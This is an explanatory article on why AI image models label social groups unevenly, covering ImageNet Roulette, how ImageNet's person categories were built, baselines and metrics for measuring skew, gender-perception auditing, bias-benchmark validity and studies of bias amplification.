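# Skewed labels of people in AI models: evidence about the dataset or bias to correct

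## How a model comes to label people, and why skewed labels divide opinion

Computer models that tag, caption or depict people often treat social groups differently. A model may label a woman in a white coat a nurse and a man in the same coat a doctor. A skew is a difference between groups in how often a model applies a label to them, whether or not that difference is wrong. Some people take a skew as evidence about who appears in the model's training data, or about who does the job. Others take it as an error that the model's makers should correct, or as a reason to delete the label. In September 2019, the website ImageNet Roulette brought this disagreement to wide public attention.

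### ImageNet Roulette

The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford made the site with the developer Leif Ryge as part of an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. The site ran a classifier, a model that takes an input, such as a photo, and assigns it one or more labels from a list of categories. A classifier learns from training data. In this case the data was photos that already had labels, and the software looked for visual patterns that go along with each label.

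Crawford and Paglen explain in *Excavating AI*, the essay that accompanied the site, that they trained the model using only the categories of people in ImageNet, a research database of more than 14 million labelled images. They left out proper nouns and used Caffe, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley. The finished classifier had 2,395 categories, according to Barber (2019) in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*.

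When someone uploaded a selfie, the program first ran a face detector. If the detector found a face, the classifier labeled it, and the site returned the photo with a box around the face and the label attached. If the detector found no face, the classifier labeled the whole scene, and the label appeared in the upper left corner. The classifier could only pick from its list of labels, which included "convict" and "debtor" as well as "politician" and "newsreader".

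Users posted the results on Twitter, and at one point the site was producing more than 100,000 labels an hour, according to The New Daily's *‘Nerd’, ‘non-smoker’, ‘wrongdoer’* (2019). Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a smiling photo and got "wrongdoer" and "offender". Newcomb reported in *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (2019) that other people with darker skin shared similar results, including "convict" and "first offender". Johnson wrote in *Everyday people* that white users mostly got occupations or other roles, while users with darker skin often got a racial label. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* described a man who uploaded several photos of himself in different clothes and settings and got "black" every time. In a picture of two presidential candidates, the site labeled Joe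 Biden "grinner" and Andrew Yang, incorrectly, "Buddhist".

These reports come from what people chose to post, not from a count, and people post a shocking label more readily than a dull one. The white reporter who wrote BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* also got "first offender", despite never having been convicted of anything. The posts show that people received such labels and suggest a skew by skin colour, but they don't show how often any group received them.

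### Where the person categories came from

ImageNet's makers wanted pictures for most English nouns, and they took the nouns from WordNet, a conceptual dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one per concept, and nests narrower concepts under broader ones. "First offender", for example, sits under "convict", which sits under "wrongdoer", then "bad person", then "person". Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 categories under "person". *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which some of ImageNet's creators co-wrote, gives 2,832. In 2009 the original team had dropped every concept whose WordNet definition carried a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but many insults carried no warning and stayed in.

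A program then collected pictures for each concept by querying several image search engines with the concept's synonyms and their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). Search engines at that time relied mostly on the captions and tags attached to a picture, and only about one result in ten showed the right concept.

To weed out the rest, the team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. More than 50,000 workers went through over 160 million candidate images, Yang and colleagues wrote in a post on the ImageNet site. A worker saw one concept, its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on those that fitted. A picture entered the dataset when enough workers agreed on it. The workers were answering yes or no to words that WordNet's compilers had written down years before, though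 some press coverage, including Smithsonian magazine's, credited them with supplying the labels. A worker who thought it absurd to look for a "debtor" in a photograph could only reject the pictures one by one. Yang and colleagues also point out that annotators tend to say yes when asked whether a concept is in an image.

### Evidence or fault

On the *ImageNet Roulette* page of his studio's site, Paglen writes that the project "lets the training set 'speak for itself'". On this reading, the output is evidence of what is in the data, and the most offensive labels are the most informative. The ImageNet team saw the same categories as a fault. Since 2018, Yang and colleagues had been looking for the causes of offensive or lopsided results and a remedy for each. In the week when Roulette spread, the team announced that it would delete more than half of ImageNet's pictures of people.

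A person can hold both views, since repairing a fault requires some evidence of it. Crawford and Paglen accept the labels as evidence, but their essay denies that deleting offensive terms or shifting the demographics offers an easy technical fix. Peter Skomoroch, an investor and former principal data scientist at LinkedIn, rejected even the evidence. Johnson quotes him calling Roulette "junk science" and saying that its makers had deliberately broken the demonstration for shock value.

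Much of this disagreement is about what the labels were evidence of. "The data" is too vague an answer, because a skew may come from the real population, the make-up of the dataset, the choice of categories and annotators, or the learning procedure.

Photo collections partly reflect an uneven world. Yang and colleagues asked crowd workers to record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 randomly chosen pictures from each of 139 person categories. In the category "first lady", 51.9% of the pictures showed someone with dark skin, because Michelle Obama was First Lady of the United States while ImageNet was being built. A classifier that learned to associate the label with dark skin would have learned something true about those years, but the association would be a poor guide to any other period.

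The make-up of a dataset can also differ from the population. Across the 139 categories, the share of pictures showing dark skin averaged only 6.2%, and men outnumbered women. Such dataset demographics, the shares of social groups among the people in a dataset, depend partly on who does the counting and how. Yang and colleagues' annotators marked 66.4% of the "rapper" pictures as showing dark skin, whereas *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes the same category as containing only Black men. Skin colour and race are different measures, which may account for some of the gap. The count also covers only categories that the team had judged inoffensive and easy to picture, so it leaves out the insulting ones that made Roulette notorious.

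The size of a category is an even worse guide to a population. Crawford and Paglen list the largest categories ("gal" with 1,664 images, "grandfather" with 1,662, "dad" with 1,643 and "chief executive officer" with 1,614) and see in these figures the outlines of a worldview. But Deng and colleagues aimed for 500 to 1,000 good images of every concept, and they collected more than 10,000 candidates for each, of which perhaps a tenth would be right. A collection built this way can easily end up with about as many chief executives as grandfathers, however many of each there are in the world.

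The choice of categories also affects how people are labelled. Including "debtor", for example, assumes that a photograph can show that someone is in debt. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the 2,832 person categories, twelve graduate students marked 1,593 as offensive or as likely to offend if misapplied. Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 brought an image to mind, and only 158 scored four or more out of five. When a concept has no typical look, search engines and annotators together tend to select the most distinctive pictures. The category "Bahamian" contained mostly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A classifier trained on those pictures would learn to recognise the costume.

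Finally, the learning procedure adds errors. A classifier uses whatever in the pixels separates one category from another, even if it has nothing to do with the meaning of the word. Yang and colleagues trained one on 143 person categories with 1,000 pictures each, 700 of them for training. It classified 55.9% of test pictures correctly overall, but 89% for "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many pictures in that category showed old artefacts with distinctive colours. ImageNet Roulette had about seventeen times as many categories, and so more chances to confuse them. *How AI Selfie App ImageNet Roulette Took the Internet by Storm* (Gat, 2019) describes an artist whom the app labelled a "nerd" in glasses, a "rape suspect" without them, and a "first offender" once he had rearranged his hair and smiled. His labels changed although the population and the dataset stayed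 the same. Johnson noticed that a dark picture of anyone could get a racial label.

### What Roulette exposed

Roulette mainly exposed the choice of categories and annotators. A classifier can return only the labels it has learned, so a slur in the output proves that the slur was on the list and that annotators had filed pictures under it. It is very weak evidence of how many people of each group were in the data. If Crawford and Paglen had kept every photo but replaced all the labels with "adult" and "child", the slurs would have vanished from the output with no change in the dataset's demographics. If they had instead kept the list and doubled the number of Black people under every heading, the classifier could still have returned slurs.

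The reported difference between white and darker-skinned users is harder to explain by the list alone, because ImageNet had categories for "White" and "Anglo-American" as well as for "Black" and "Zulu". The make-up of the dataset may have contributed. If few of the people under the job categories had dark skin, the classifier could have learned to treat dark skin as a clue to an ethnic category. This explanation fits the 6.2% figure but remains a guess, because nobody has published the demographics for all the categories Roulette used, and the reports of the difference come from social media posts.

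The site also reveals little about the models in common use at the time. Most of those learned from a smaller version of ImageNet, made for an annual competition, which had 1,000 categories and only three for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that he worried more about people who happen to appear in pictures of other things. About 15% of the "nonperson" images include people, and a model can learn to associate, say, Black people with the label "basketball" even if it has no category for people.

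### Lyons's criticism

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Michael Lyons of Ritsumeikan University in Japan objects that Crawford and Paglen's essay treats very different training sets as one kind of thing. Some research groups photograph volunteers in a laboratory, with their consent and under written terms of use, while others scrape pictures in bulk from the internet. Lyons discloses that he is one of the three creators of JAFFE, the essay's worked example, which consists of photos of ten Japanese women posing facial expressions. JAFFE came from a laboratory, and in his view Crawford and Paglen broke its terms of use and the principle of informed consent when they exhibited the women's faces in Milan and Paris.

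Lyons also objects to Crawford and Paglen's claims that JAFFE's purpose was to help machines recognise emotions and that it assumes a fixed relationship between a woman's expression and her true emotional state. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he answers that he and his colleagues made it in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. They asked volunteers to pose six expressions and a neutral face, and sixty Japanese women then rated the pictures on a five-level scale for each of six words. Each picture's label records only the pose the researchers requested, as stated in a note supplied with the images. The raters often saw a different emotion. Fear was the top-rated word for just 25% of the fear poses, compared with 31% for surprise and 28% for disgust. Judgements also varied with the annotators' background. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants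 but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger.

Lyons seems to be right about JAFFE's purpose, and the documentation he cites supports him. But part of the essay's concern remains even in his own history of the dataset, because other researchers did train classifiers on JAFFE, and a classifier given only the pose labels learns nothing from the ratings or the note. His criticism also doesn't resolve the concern about ImageNet's categories, and he himself calls some of those labels "bizarre and demeaning". He does establish that one has to know how a picture got its label before inferring anything from that label. A JAFFE picture is labeled "fear" because a researcher asked for that expression, whereas an ImageNet picture is labeled "loser" because a search engine returned it for that word and several strangers clicked on it.

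The same question now arises for models that have no fixed list of labels, such as those that caption photos or generate pictures from text, and the many chatbots that do both. When one of them calls a woman a nurse or draws a man for "doctor", the cause may again be the population, the dataset, the words people attached to the training pictures or the learning procedure. But these models have no equivalent of the 2,832 categories for an outsider to look through.

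## Measuring a skew and choosing what to compare it with

Whether a skew is large or small depends on the baseline, the figure one compares it with. If women make up 88% of the people a model tags as nurses, that looks far too high to someone who expects half, but about right to someone who knows what share of nurses in the United States are women. People who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about a model because they use different baselines.

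The differences are easier to follow with an invented hospital that has 1,000 staff: 500 women (350 nurses and 150 doctors) and 500 men (150 nurses and 350 doctors). A model receives one photo of each person and tags it either "nurse" or "doctor". It gives the "nurse" tag to all 350 female nurses, 80 of the female doctors, 60 of the male nurses and none of the male doctors. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, mention real image taggers that systematically apply "nurse" to pictures of female doctors.

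The model uses the tag "nurse" 490 times, and 430 of those tags go to women, so:

women's share of "nurse" tags = 430 ÷ 490 = 87.8%

### Four baselines

Subtracting a baseline from this share gives the size of the skew.

| Baseline | Formula | Women's share | Skew of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 ÷ number of groups | 50% | +38 points |
| True labels of the images tested | female nurses shown ÷ all nurses shown | 70% | +18 points |
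| Training data | women labelled "nurse" ÷ all people labelled "nurse" in the training data | 80% (invented) | +8 points |
| Workforce statistics | women working as nurses ÷ all working nurses | 87.3% | +0.5 points |

The workforce figure is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' actual estimate for registered nurses in 2025. It is an average over eleven months because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.

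The model comes close to that figure only by coincidence, since it tagged 80 of the 150 female doctors, or 53%, as nurses. The hospital has a smaller share of women among its nurses than the country does, and the model's mistakes made up the difference. A model that made no mistakes would have produced 70%, which is 17 points from the national figure. The other tag doesn't match the national data either. Only 70 of the 510 "doctor" tags, or 14%, go to women, who make up 41.7% of the bureau's largest category of physicians.

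A workforce baseline also depends on the job category chosen. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. "Cleaner" could mean janitors, whom they put at about 29% women, or maids and housekeepers, at about 89%, so they used a weighted average of 46%. The models drew women in 8% to 20% of the cleaner pictures, which is 9 to 21 percentage points below the janitor figure and 69 to 81 points below the housekeeper figure. The bureau's 2025 figures for the two jobs are 36.2% and 86.4%, and weighting those by the number of workers gives 55%.

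The choice of baseline can change which model comes out ahead. The oldest version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested was on average 28.9 points away from an even split between men and women, and the newest was 29.1 points away. But when they were compared with the workforce, the newest version did better, with an average shortfall of women of 20.4 points, down from 27.1 in the oldest.

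Equal shares is the easiest baseline to use because it requires no data, and some common measures have it built in. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, describe two of them. MaxSkew applies to image search. One takes the top results for a neutral phrase such as "a photo of a doctor", works out each gender's share, divides it by one half and takes the logarithm:

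MaxSkew = the largest value, across genders, of log(share ÷ 0.5)

MaxSkew is zero for an even split. If a search for "nurse" in the hospital returned the 490 photos the model had tagged, MaxSkew would be 0.56. If it returned exactly the 500 real nurses, MaxSkew would still be 0.34, so a perfect search would count as biased.

The other measure, YGap, is for models that answer questions about a photo. It is the share of men for whom the model answers "yes" minus the share of women. For "Is this person a nurse?" the hospital model's YGap is 12% − 86% = −74 points, and a model that was always right would get 30% − 70% = −40 points. Equal rates are a better comparison for the questions Hirota and colleagues asked their models, such as whether the person is selfish. A photo doesn't show that, so there is no true difference for the model to reproduce.

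Comparing a tagger's labels with the true labels is the fairest test of its own mistakes, since a tagger that makes none scores zero. This requires someone to know the true labels. Staff records could confirm who is a nurse, but CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity faces, includes the label "attractive", which no record can confirm.

Comparing the output with the training data instead isolates what the model added. A skew larger than the one in the training data is called bias amplification, and in the hospital the amplification would be 8 points. Outsiders need access to the training data to make this comparison.

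Comparing a skew with several baselines can help locate its source. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) collected up to four descriptions of each picture: labels and captions from people, and labels and captions from the system. If the system's caption leaves out a person whom the human labels include, the system may have introduced the omission or learned it from human captions with the same gap. If the human caption for that picture mentions the person, the omission arose in the system.

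### Equal error rates

A group's share of tags can be correct even when individual tags are wrong. A second model might also tag 80 female doctors as nurses, but miss 80 female nurses and label every man correctly. Women would then receive 350 of its 500 "nurse" tags, which matches their true share of 70%, but the model would still mislabel 53% of the female doctors.

A separate test therefore compares how often a model goes wrong for each group. For the original hospital model:

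- doctors tagged "nurse" ÷ all doctors = 80 ÷ 150 = 53% for women, and 0 ÷ 350 = 0% for men
- nurses tagged "doctor" ÷ all nurses = 0 ÷ 350 = 0% for women, and 90 ÷ 150 = 60% for men

An audit's conclusion can depend heavily on which error rate it reports. Every mistake the model makes follows the stereotype, and the people it mislabels are all female doctors or male nurses. An auditor who published only the overall rates would still report near-equality, because the model is wrong about 80 of 500 women (16%) and 90 of 500 men (18%).

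The best-known use of this test is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined commercial services that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to the summary in *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have averaged the error rate for darker-skinned women with the lower rate for another group.

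High accuracy can be misleading when a label is rare. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports that a classifier for attractiveness reached 92% accuracy on the faces of older men, but an average precision of only 0.40. Average precision measures how well a model ranks the faces that have a label above those that don't. The gap is probably due to the base rate, which is how common the label is in the group. If annotators called few older men attractive, a model can be right about most of them by answering "no" and still be poor at picking out the exceptions.

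### Five families of measurement

Skew can be measured in ways other than shares and error rates. Katzman and colleagues reviewed how researchers had measured unfairness in image taggers and sorted the measures into five families.

To measure **incidence**, the auditor lists unacceptable tags, pictures or pairings and looks for them. The slurs in ImageNet Roulette's output would count, and so would the pairing Google Photos once produced when it tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas". One case is enough, so the auditor needs no baseline. But the method misses whatever the auditor didn't list. "Nurse" isn't an insult, so a search for offensive tags would find nothing in the hospital. An auditor who had listed "nurse" on a female doctor as a bad pairing would find 80 cases.

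**Distribution.** This family includes the comparisons of shares with the baselines above. It can detect a skew even when every tag is correct, for example when a system mostly tags men by profession and women by appearance, but it doesn't show which individuals got the wrong tag. The hospital model could have reached the same 430 women and 60 men, and so the same 88% share, by tagging all 150 female doctors, 280 of the female nurses and 60 male doctors as nurses.

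**Performance.** The auditor compares accuracy or error rates between groups, which reveals the 53%. This requires knowing the right answers, and an auditor using it would find no fault with the tagger that correctly describes men by their jobs and women by their looks.

**Perturbation.** The auditor changes one aspect of a picture and checks whether the tag changes. Researchers have photographed people again in wigs, generated faces with altered features, and paired similar photos of male and female chief executives. In the hospital, the auditor could shorten a female doctor's hair in her photo and leave her coat and stethoscope alone. If the tag changed from "nurse" to "doctor", the model would be using hair as a proxy feature, a visible trait that accompanies a category in the training data. Such a change is the most direct evidence of a cause, provided the edit changed nothing else. The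 test doesn't measure how often the mistake happens in ordinary photos.

Some researchers examine the model itself. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a tag, and might show that a model relied on a truck when it wrongly tagged a woman "man". Others test whether a model's internal representation encodes gender even though its makers never meant it to apply gender tags. Both methods require access to the model, and neither proves that gender affected a tag. A model may encode gender without using it for a given tag, and a highlighted face could mean that hair, age or expression made the difference. In the CelebA audit, the maps highlighted the centre of the face for selected young women and the upper forehead for older men, but the two groups differed in both age and gender, so the maps could not separate the effects.

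No family of measures is decisive, partly because each misses things that another can find. Katzman and colleagues add a further reason. They distinguish four types of representational harm (harm to a group's standing) and give examples of how each family could measure each type. The method alone therefore doesn't show which harm the researchers were worried about, so they recommend that researchers name it. Wang and colleagues used several measures for each harm and treated some only as upper bounds, to help an auditor decide where to look more closely.

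### How auditors decide who is a woman

The hospital example assumes that each person's gender is known. Auditors of web photos rarely know it and usually work with perceived gender, which an observer or a model assigns from appearance. These assignments can themselves be skewed.

Human observers disagree, especially about finer categories. For *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three non-experts labelled faces by gender and skin type, and the majority decided each person's gender. They agreed so rarely on two neighbouring skin types that the researchers merged those categories.

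Models now do much of this work, and on clear pictures they do it well. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three tools on 1,832 faces from generated images of groups with a stated race and gender, such as three Black women. FairFace and CLIP matched the requested gender more than 99% of the time and the requested race 95% to 96% of the time. DeepFace's rates were 93% and 88%. However, the test treated the prompt as the correct answer, and a face generated to match a prompt is probably easier to classify than one in an ordinary photo. The scoring tool in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 generated images. The disagreements were mostly about ambiguous images, such as one with an obscured face.

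Gupta and Brown relied on DeepFace to label the images and checked it on only 50 images. One of the two researchers judged these alone and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Gupta and Brown admit that this is a weak check, but argue that only an implausibly large and one-sided error could account for their main result, that 76.4% of the images showed men. That is a fair defence of a result so far from 50%, but it wouldn't work for a gap of a few points.

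It also wouldn't make an error rate for a small group reliable. Suppose a tool assigns gender to the hospital staff with 97% accuracy, making only 30 mistakes in 1,000. If all 30 are short-haired female doctors classified as men, and the tagging model correctly labelled all of them as doctors, the auditor will count 120 female doctors instead of 150. The 80 female doctors the tagging model mislabelled will then make up 67% of the group instead of 53%. Such mistakes are plausible, since the tool and the tagging model may both rely on hair.

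One precaution is to use a classifier that can leave a person's gender undecided. The three models that labelled people in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) could use "mixed" or "unclear" as well as "male" or "female". None of these labels covers people who are neither men nor women. *Fairness through Feedback* cites a 2019 test in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all.

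Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, try to work out when perceived gender is good enough. They argue that discrimination often depends on how someone looks to others. For example, a non-binary person whom a stranger takes for a woman may still face harassment aimed at women. A person in a generated image has no gender identity, so perceived gender is the only kind to measure. But perceived gender is unsuited to measuring discrimination against transgender and non-binary people, because the method tends to misclassify them.

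Dong and Wang also argue that predicting gender always restricts people's freedom to define their own gender, even when the resulting statistic is valid. They would allow it only in audits whose benefits no reasonable alternative could achieve, and only for conclusions about groups. They advise keeping a tool's graded scores, because forcing every face into one of two categories can distort the totals.

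### Whether bias benchmarks measure bias

Auditors often compare models using a benchmark, a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. A benchmark is valid if its score reflects what it is supposed to measure, and recent work casts doubt on the validity of several popular ones.

Hirota and colleagues examined four sets of photos that researchers use to test for gender bias. Men and women in these photos tend to appear with different objects and in different places. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in a picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The team then altered the surroundings without changing the people. Blacking out a random 10% of the objects changed the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average, and slightly blurring the background changed its score on one benchmark by 166%. Changing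 the brightness, which has little connection with gender in most of these photos, usually affected scores much less.

These percentages are relative to the original score, so they can exaggerate changes to small scores. A gap that grows from 2 points to 5, for example, has changed by 150%. Hirota and colleagues left out scores near zero for this reason. They conclude that the benchmarks partly measure the effect of objects and backgrounds rather than gender, and they recommend publishing a score's sensitivity to such changes alongside the score. Their finding matters most for claims about causes. If the hospital photographed its female doctors at bedsides and its male doctors in operating theatres, the model's labels might depend on the room. The model would still label 53% of the female doctors as nurses, but a correction aimed at faces or hair would not fix those labels.

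Another way to check a benchmark is to see whether it agrees with others meant to measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks of text questions and compared the resulting rankings. A benchmark's gender questions agreed more closely with its own race questions than with another benchmark's gender questions, so the design of the test mattered more than the group it was about. If gender bias were one measurable property, two tests of it should rank the models alike. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement doesn't prove that any one test is bad, because bias may be several different things.

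The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, such as which of two gym-goers, Maria or John, is strong. A model can wrongly pick John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The same researchers found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

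The other benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict from details such as race, gender, age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It also uses the equal-shares baseline, giving the best score to models that predict high incomes equally often for every group. Models with more general knowledge tended to score worse, and this correlation was stronger than the benchmark's correlation with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues suggest that these models had learned real differences in income between groups. If so, the same predictions might have scored well against people's actual incomes.

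## How an uneven dataset becomes uneven labels

Models learn differences between groups, such as a gap in income, because those differences help them predict the labels in their training data. A model learns how common each label is and which visible traits go along with it, uses both to estimate which label fits, and then gives a single answer. Reducing the estimate to a single answer can turn a moderate imbalance in the dataset into an extreme one in the model's labels.

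### From a majority to a rule

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photos of women in hospital uniform, 750 labelled "nurse" and 250 labelled "doctor". The model's starting estimate for a new photo of a woman in uniform is the base rate, a 75% chance that she is a nurse. If the photo is clear and her name badge reads "Dr", the estimate should fall close to zero. A blurred photo hardly changes it.

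A classifier usually has to return one label, and it returns the most likely one. If every photo is blurred, "nurse" is always the most likely label, so the model tags 100% of the women as nurses even though it has correctly learned that only 75% of them are. Always answering "nurse" gives the highest possible accuracy, 75%. Assigning the tags at random, with three "nurse" tags for every "doctor" tag, would preserve the 75% share but would be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

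The exaggeration isn't in the model's estimates, which would all be near 75% for the blurred photos. An auditor could recover the share in the training data from those estimates, but not from the tags alone.

The base rate also depends on who is in the picture. If most men in the training photos are labeled "doctor", anything that separates men from women helps the model predict the job. Hair length or clothing can serve as a proxy feature, so the model doesn't need a category for gender.

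Colour can be such a proxy. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, took generated pictures of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible, and varied only the colour of the hat or scrubs. They measured whether a model's internal representation of each picture was closer to words like "man" and "husband" or to words like "woman" and "wife". A pink hat roughly halved the construction workers' association with male words. Nurses in pink scrubs were more than twice as strongly associated with female words as nurses in blue scrubs. A shift like this may not change the final label, but it shows that the model has learned to connect colour with gender.

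Asking a model to explain its labels is a poor way to find the proxies it uses. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), one small model's explanations included "smiling" as a reason to label a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker, so smiling can't explain why the labels differed.

### How much skew the best possible classifier adds

How far the tags depart from the base rate depends on how much the pictures reveal. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, derived a formula for a classifier that chooses between two labels and makes as few errors as possible. They assumed that the features of the pictures follow a bell curve for each label, with the same spread for both, and that the features are independent of one another among pictures with the same label. The result then depends on only two numbers:

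- p is the share of the commoner label in the data.
- D is the distance between the average pictures of the two labels, in standard deviations. At D = 0 the pictures reveal nothing.

The excess B is the amount by which the commoner label's share of the output exceeds p:

β = −log(p/(1−p)) / D

B = 1 − p − (1−p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In the hospital example, Φ(β + D/2) is the share of female doctors whom the classifier labels correctly, and Φ(β − D/2) is the share of female nurses whom it wrongly labels doctors. The term β represents the head start that "nurse" gets from its base rate, and dividing by D makes the head start count for more when the pictures reveal little. With p = 0.75, the formula gives:

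| Separation D | Women tagged "nurse" | Excess B | Female doctors labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 24 points | 3% | 75% |
| 1 | 89% | 14 points | 27% | 78% |
| 2 | 79% | 4 points | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | 76% | 1 point | 87% | 94% |

The same dataset can therefore produce labels with a skew close to its own or labels that leave out almost all of the minority. Most of the errors fall on female doctors. At D = 0.5, the classifier correctly labels three quarters of all the women but mislabels 97% of the female doctors.

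Leino and colleagues point out that removing this excess would reduce accuracy, since the classifier already makes the fewest errors possible. At D = 0.5, moving the cut-off until only 75% of the women get the "nurse" tag would lower accuracy from 75% to about 69%.

They also tested the formula on four public datasets that roughly met its assumptions. In a diabetes dataset, the more common label made up 66% of the data and 74% of the classifier's output, compared with a predicted share of about 75%. In a dataset about drug use, the label's share rose from 78% to 90%, against a prediction of about 94%. None of the four contained pictures of people, and the features of such pictures are rarely independent, so for image taggers the formula indicates only the direction and rough size of the effect.

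### A skew from balanced data

If both labels are equally common, β is zero and so is the excess, no matter how blurred the pictures are. A balanced dataset therefore gives balanced labels, but only when the classifier is ideal. Leino and colleagues found that ordinary training can depart systematically from that ideal.

The cause they identified is a surplus of weak features. For example, one strong feature might point to "doctor" and another to "nurse", while a thousand weak ones, such as the colour of the walls, nearly all point to "nurse". Each weak feature should get a very small weight, but gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to give weak features too much weight when there is too little data. These errors add up because nearly all the weak features point to "nurse"; if the features pointed in both directions, the errors would largely cancel out.

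Leino and colleagues built artificial data of this kind, with labels split exactly 50:50, one strong feature for each label and 1,000 weak features that all favoured the same label. The trained classifiers gave that label to about 74% of cases. In similar tests the excess shrank as the training set grew, as one would expect if the weights were slowly approaching their proper values.

The evidence from real photos is less clear. A network that learned the "attractive" label from CelebA, where the two labels are almost equally common, had an excess of 7.7 points. Removing its weaker features reduced this to 0.2 points and slightly improved accuracy. That suggests the weak features caused the excess, but the team had chosen which features to remove by searching for the smallest skew. The network's features were also split almost evenly between the two labels, so a simple surplus of features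 on one side can't explain the excess.

Balanced data can also leave a model less accurate for one group. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a network to estimate age from faces, using the same number of photos and the same spread of ages for each perceived racial group. They trained it on each group separately and on all the groups together. Joint training widened the accuracy gap between faces labelled Black and those of every other group but one. For faces labelled white, the gaps were smaller than with separate training. Bell and Sagun call this widening of accuracy gaps "amplification", which is different from an increase in a group's share of a label.

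A gap in accuracy can still skew labels when the base rates are identical. Suppose 75% of both the women and the men in a set of photos are nurses, but D is 2 for the women and 1 for the men. The best classifier for each group would tag 79% of the women and 89% of the men as nurses.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) derived similar accuracy gaps mathematically for simplified, linear networks. In their theory, a single model trained on all the groups together can widen the gap even when the groups are equal in size, and making the model larger doesn't always close it. They caution that the mechanism may differ in the nonlinear networks people use in practice.

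### The cooking pictures

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurement of bias amplification. Its model predicted the activity in a picture and who was doing it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data but only 16% in the model's output. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%.

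These are extreme cases. Across 212 activities, the gender already in the majority gained 5 points on average, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Where one gender had at least 70% of the training pictures, the average gain was 7 points. A separate model for 66 kinds of object, trained on the photo collection COCO, showed a similar pattern.

The base rate alone probably doesn't explain the cooking result. An ideal classifier that only had to tell men from women would go from 67% women to 84% if D were about 0.75, but it would then get the person's gender right only 70% of the time. Gender is usually easier to tell than that in photos of people cooking. But the model predicted the activity and the person's gender together, so it could also have labeled a woman doing something else as cooking.

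Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the output without retraining the model. They required the share of men for each activity to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in the training data. Their program labelled a batch of pictures, checked the shares, slightly lowered the scores of any combination of gender and activity that was too frequent, and labelled the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. They didn't use the true labels of the test pictures, but they assumed that the share of men in each activity was the same there as in the training data.

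The correction reduced average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points in both cases. It achieved less for cooking, where the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of the 33% in the training data. Even complete success would only have restored the imbalance in the training data, which many critics would want to change.

### The basketball pictures

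Two groups can appear about equally often in a label's training pictures, and a model can still learn to associate the label with one of them. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reports that about 55% of ImageNet's training pictures for "basketball" showed at least one white person and 53% showed at least one Black person.

They then looked for the pictures most typical of the model's basketball label. They altered the pixels in tiny steps meant to change the label. They called pictures that kept the label after ten steps "prototypes" and pictures that lost it after one step "criticisms". About 78% of the prototypes showed a Black person and 44% a white person. Among the criticisms, 20% showed a Black person and 90% a white person.

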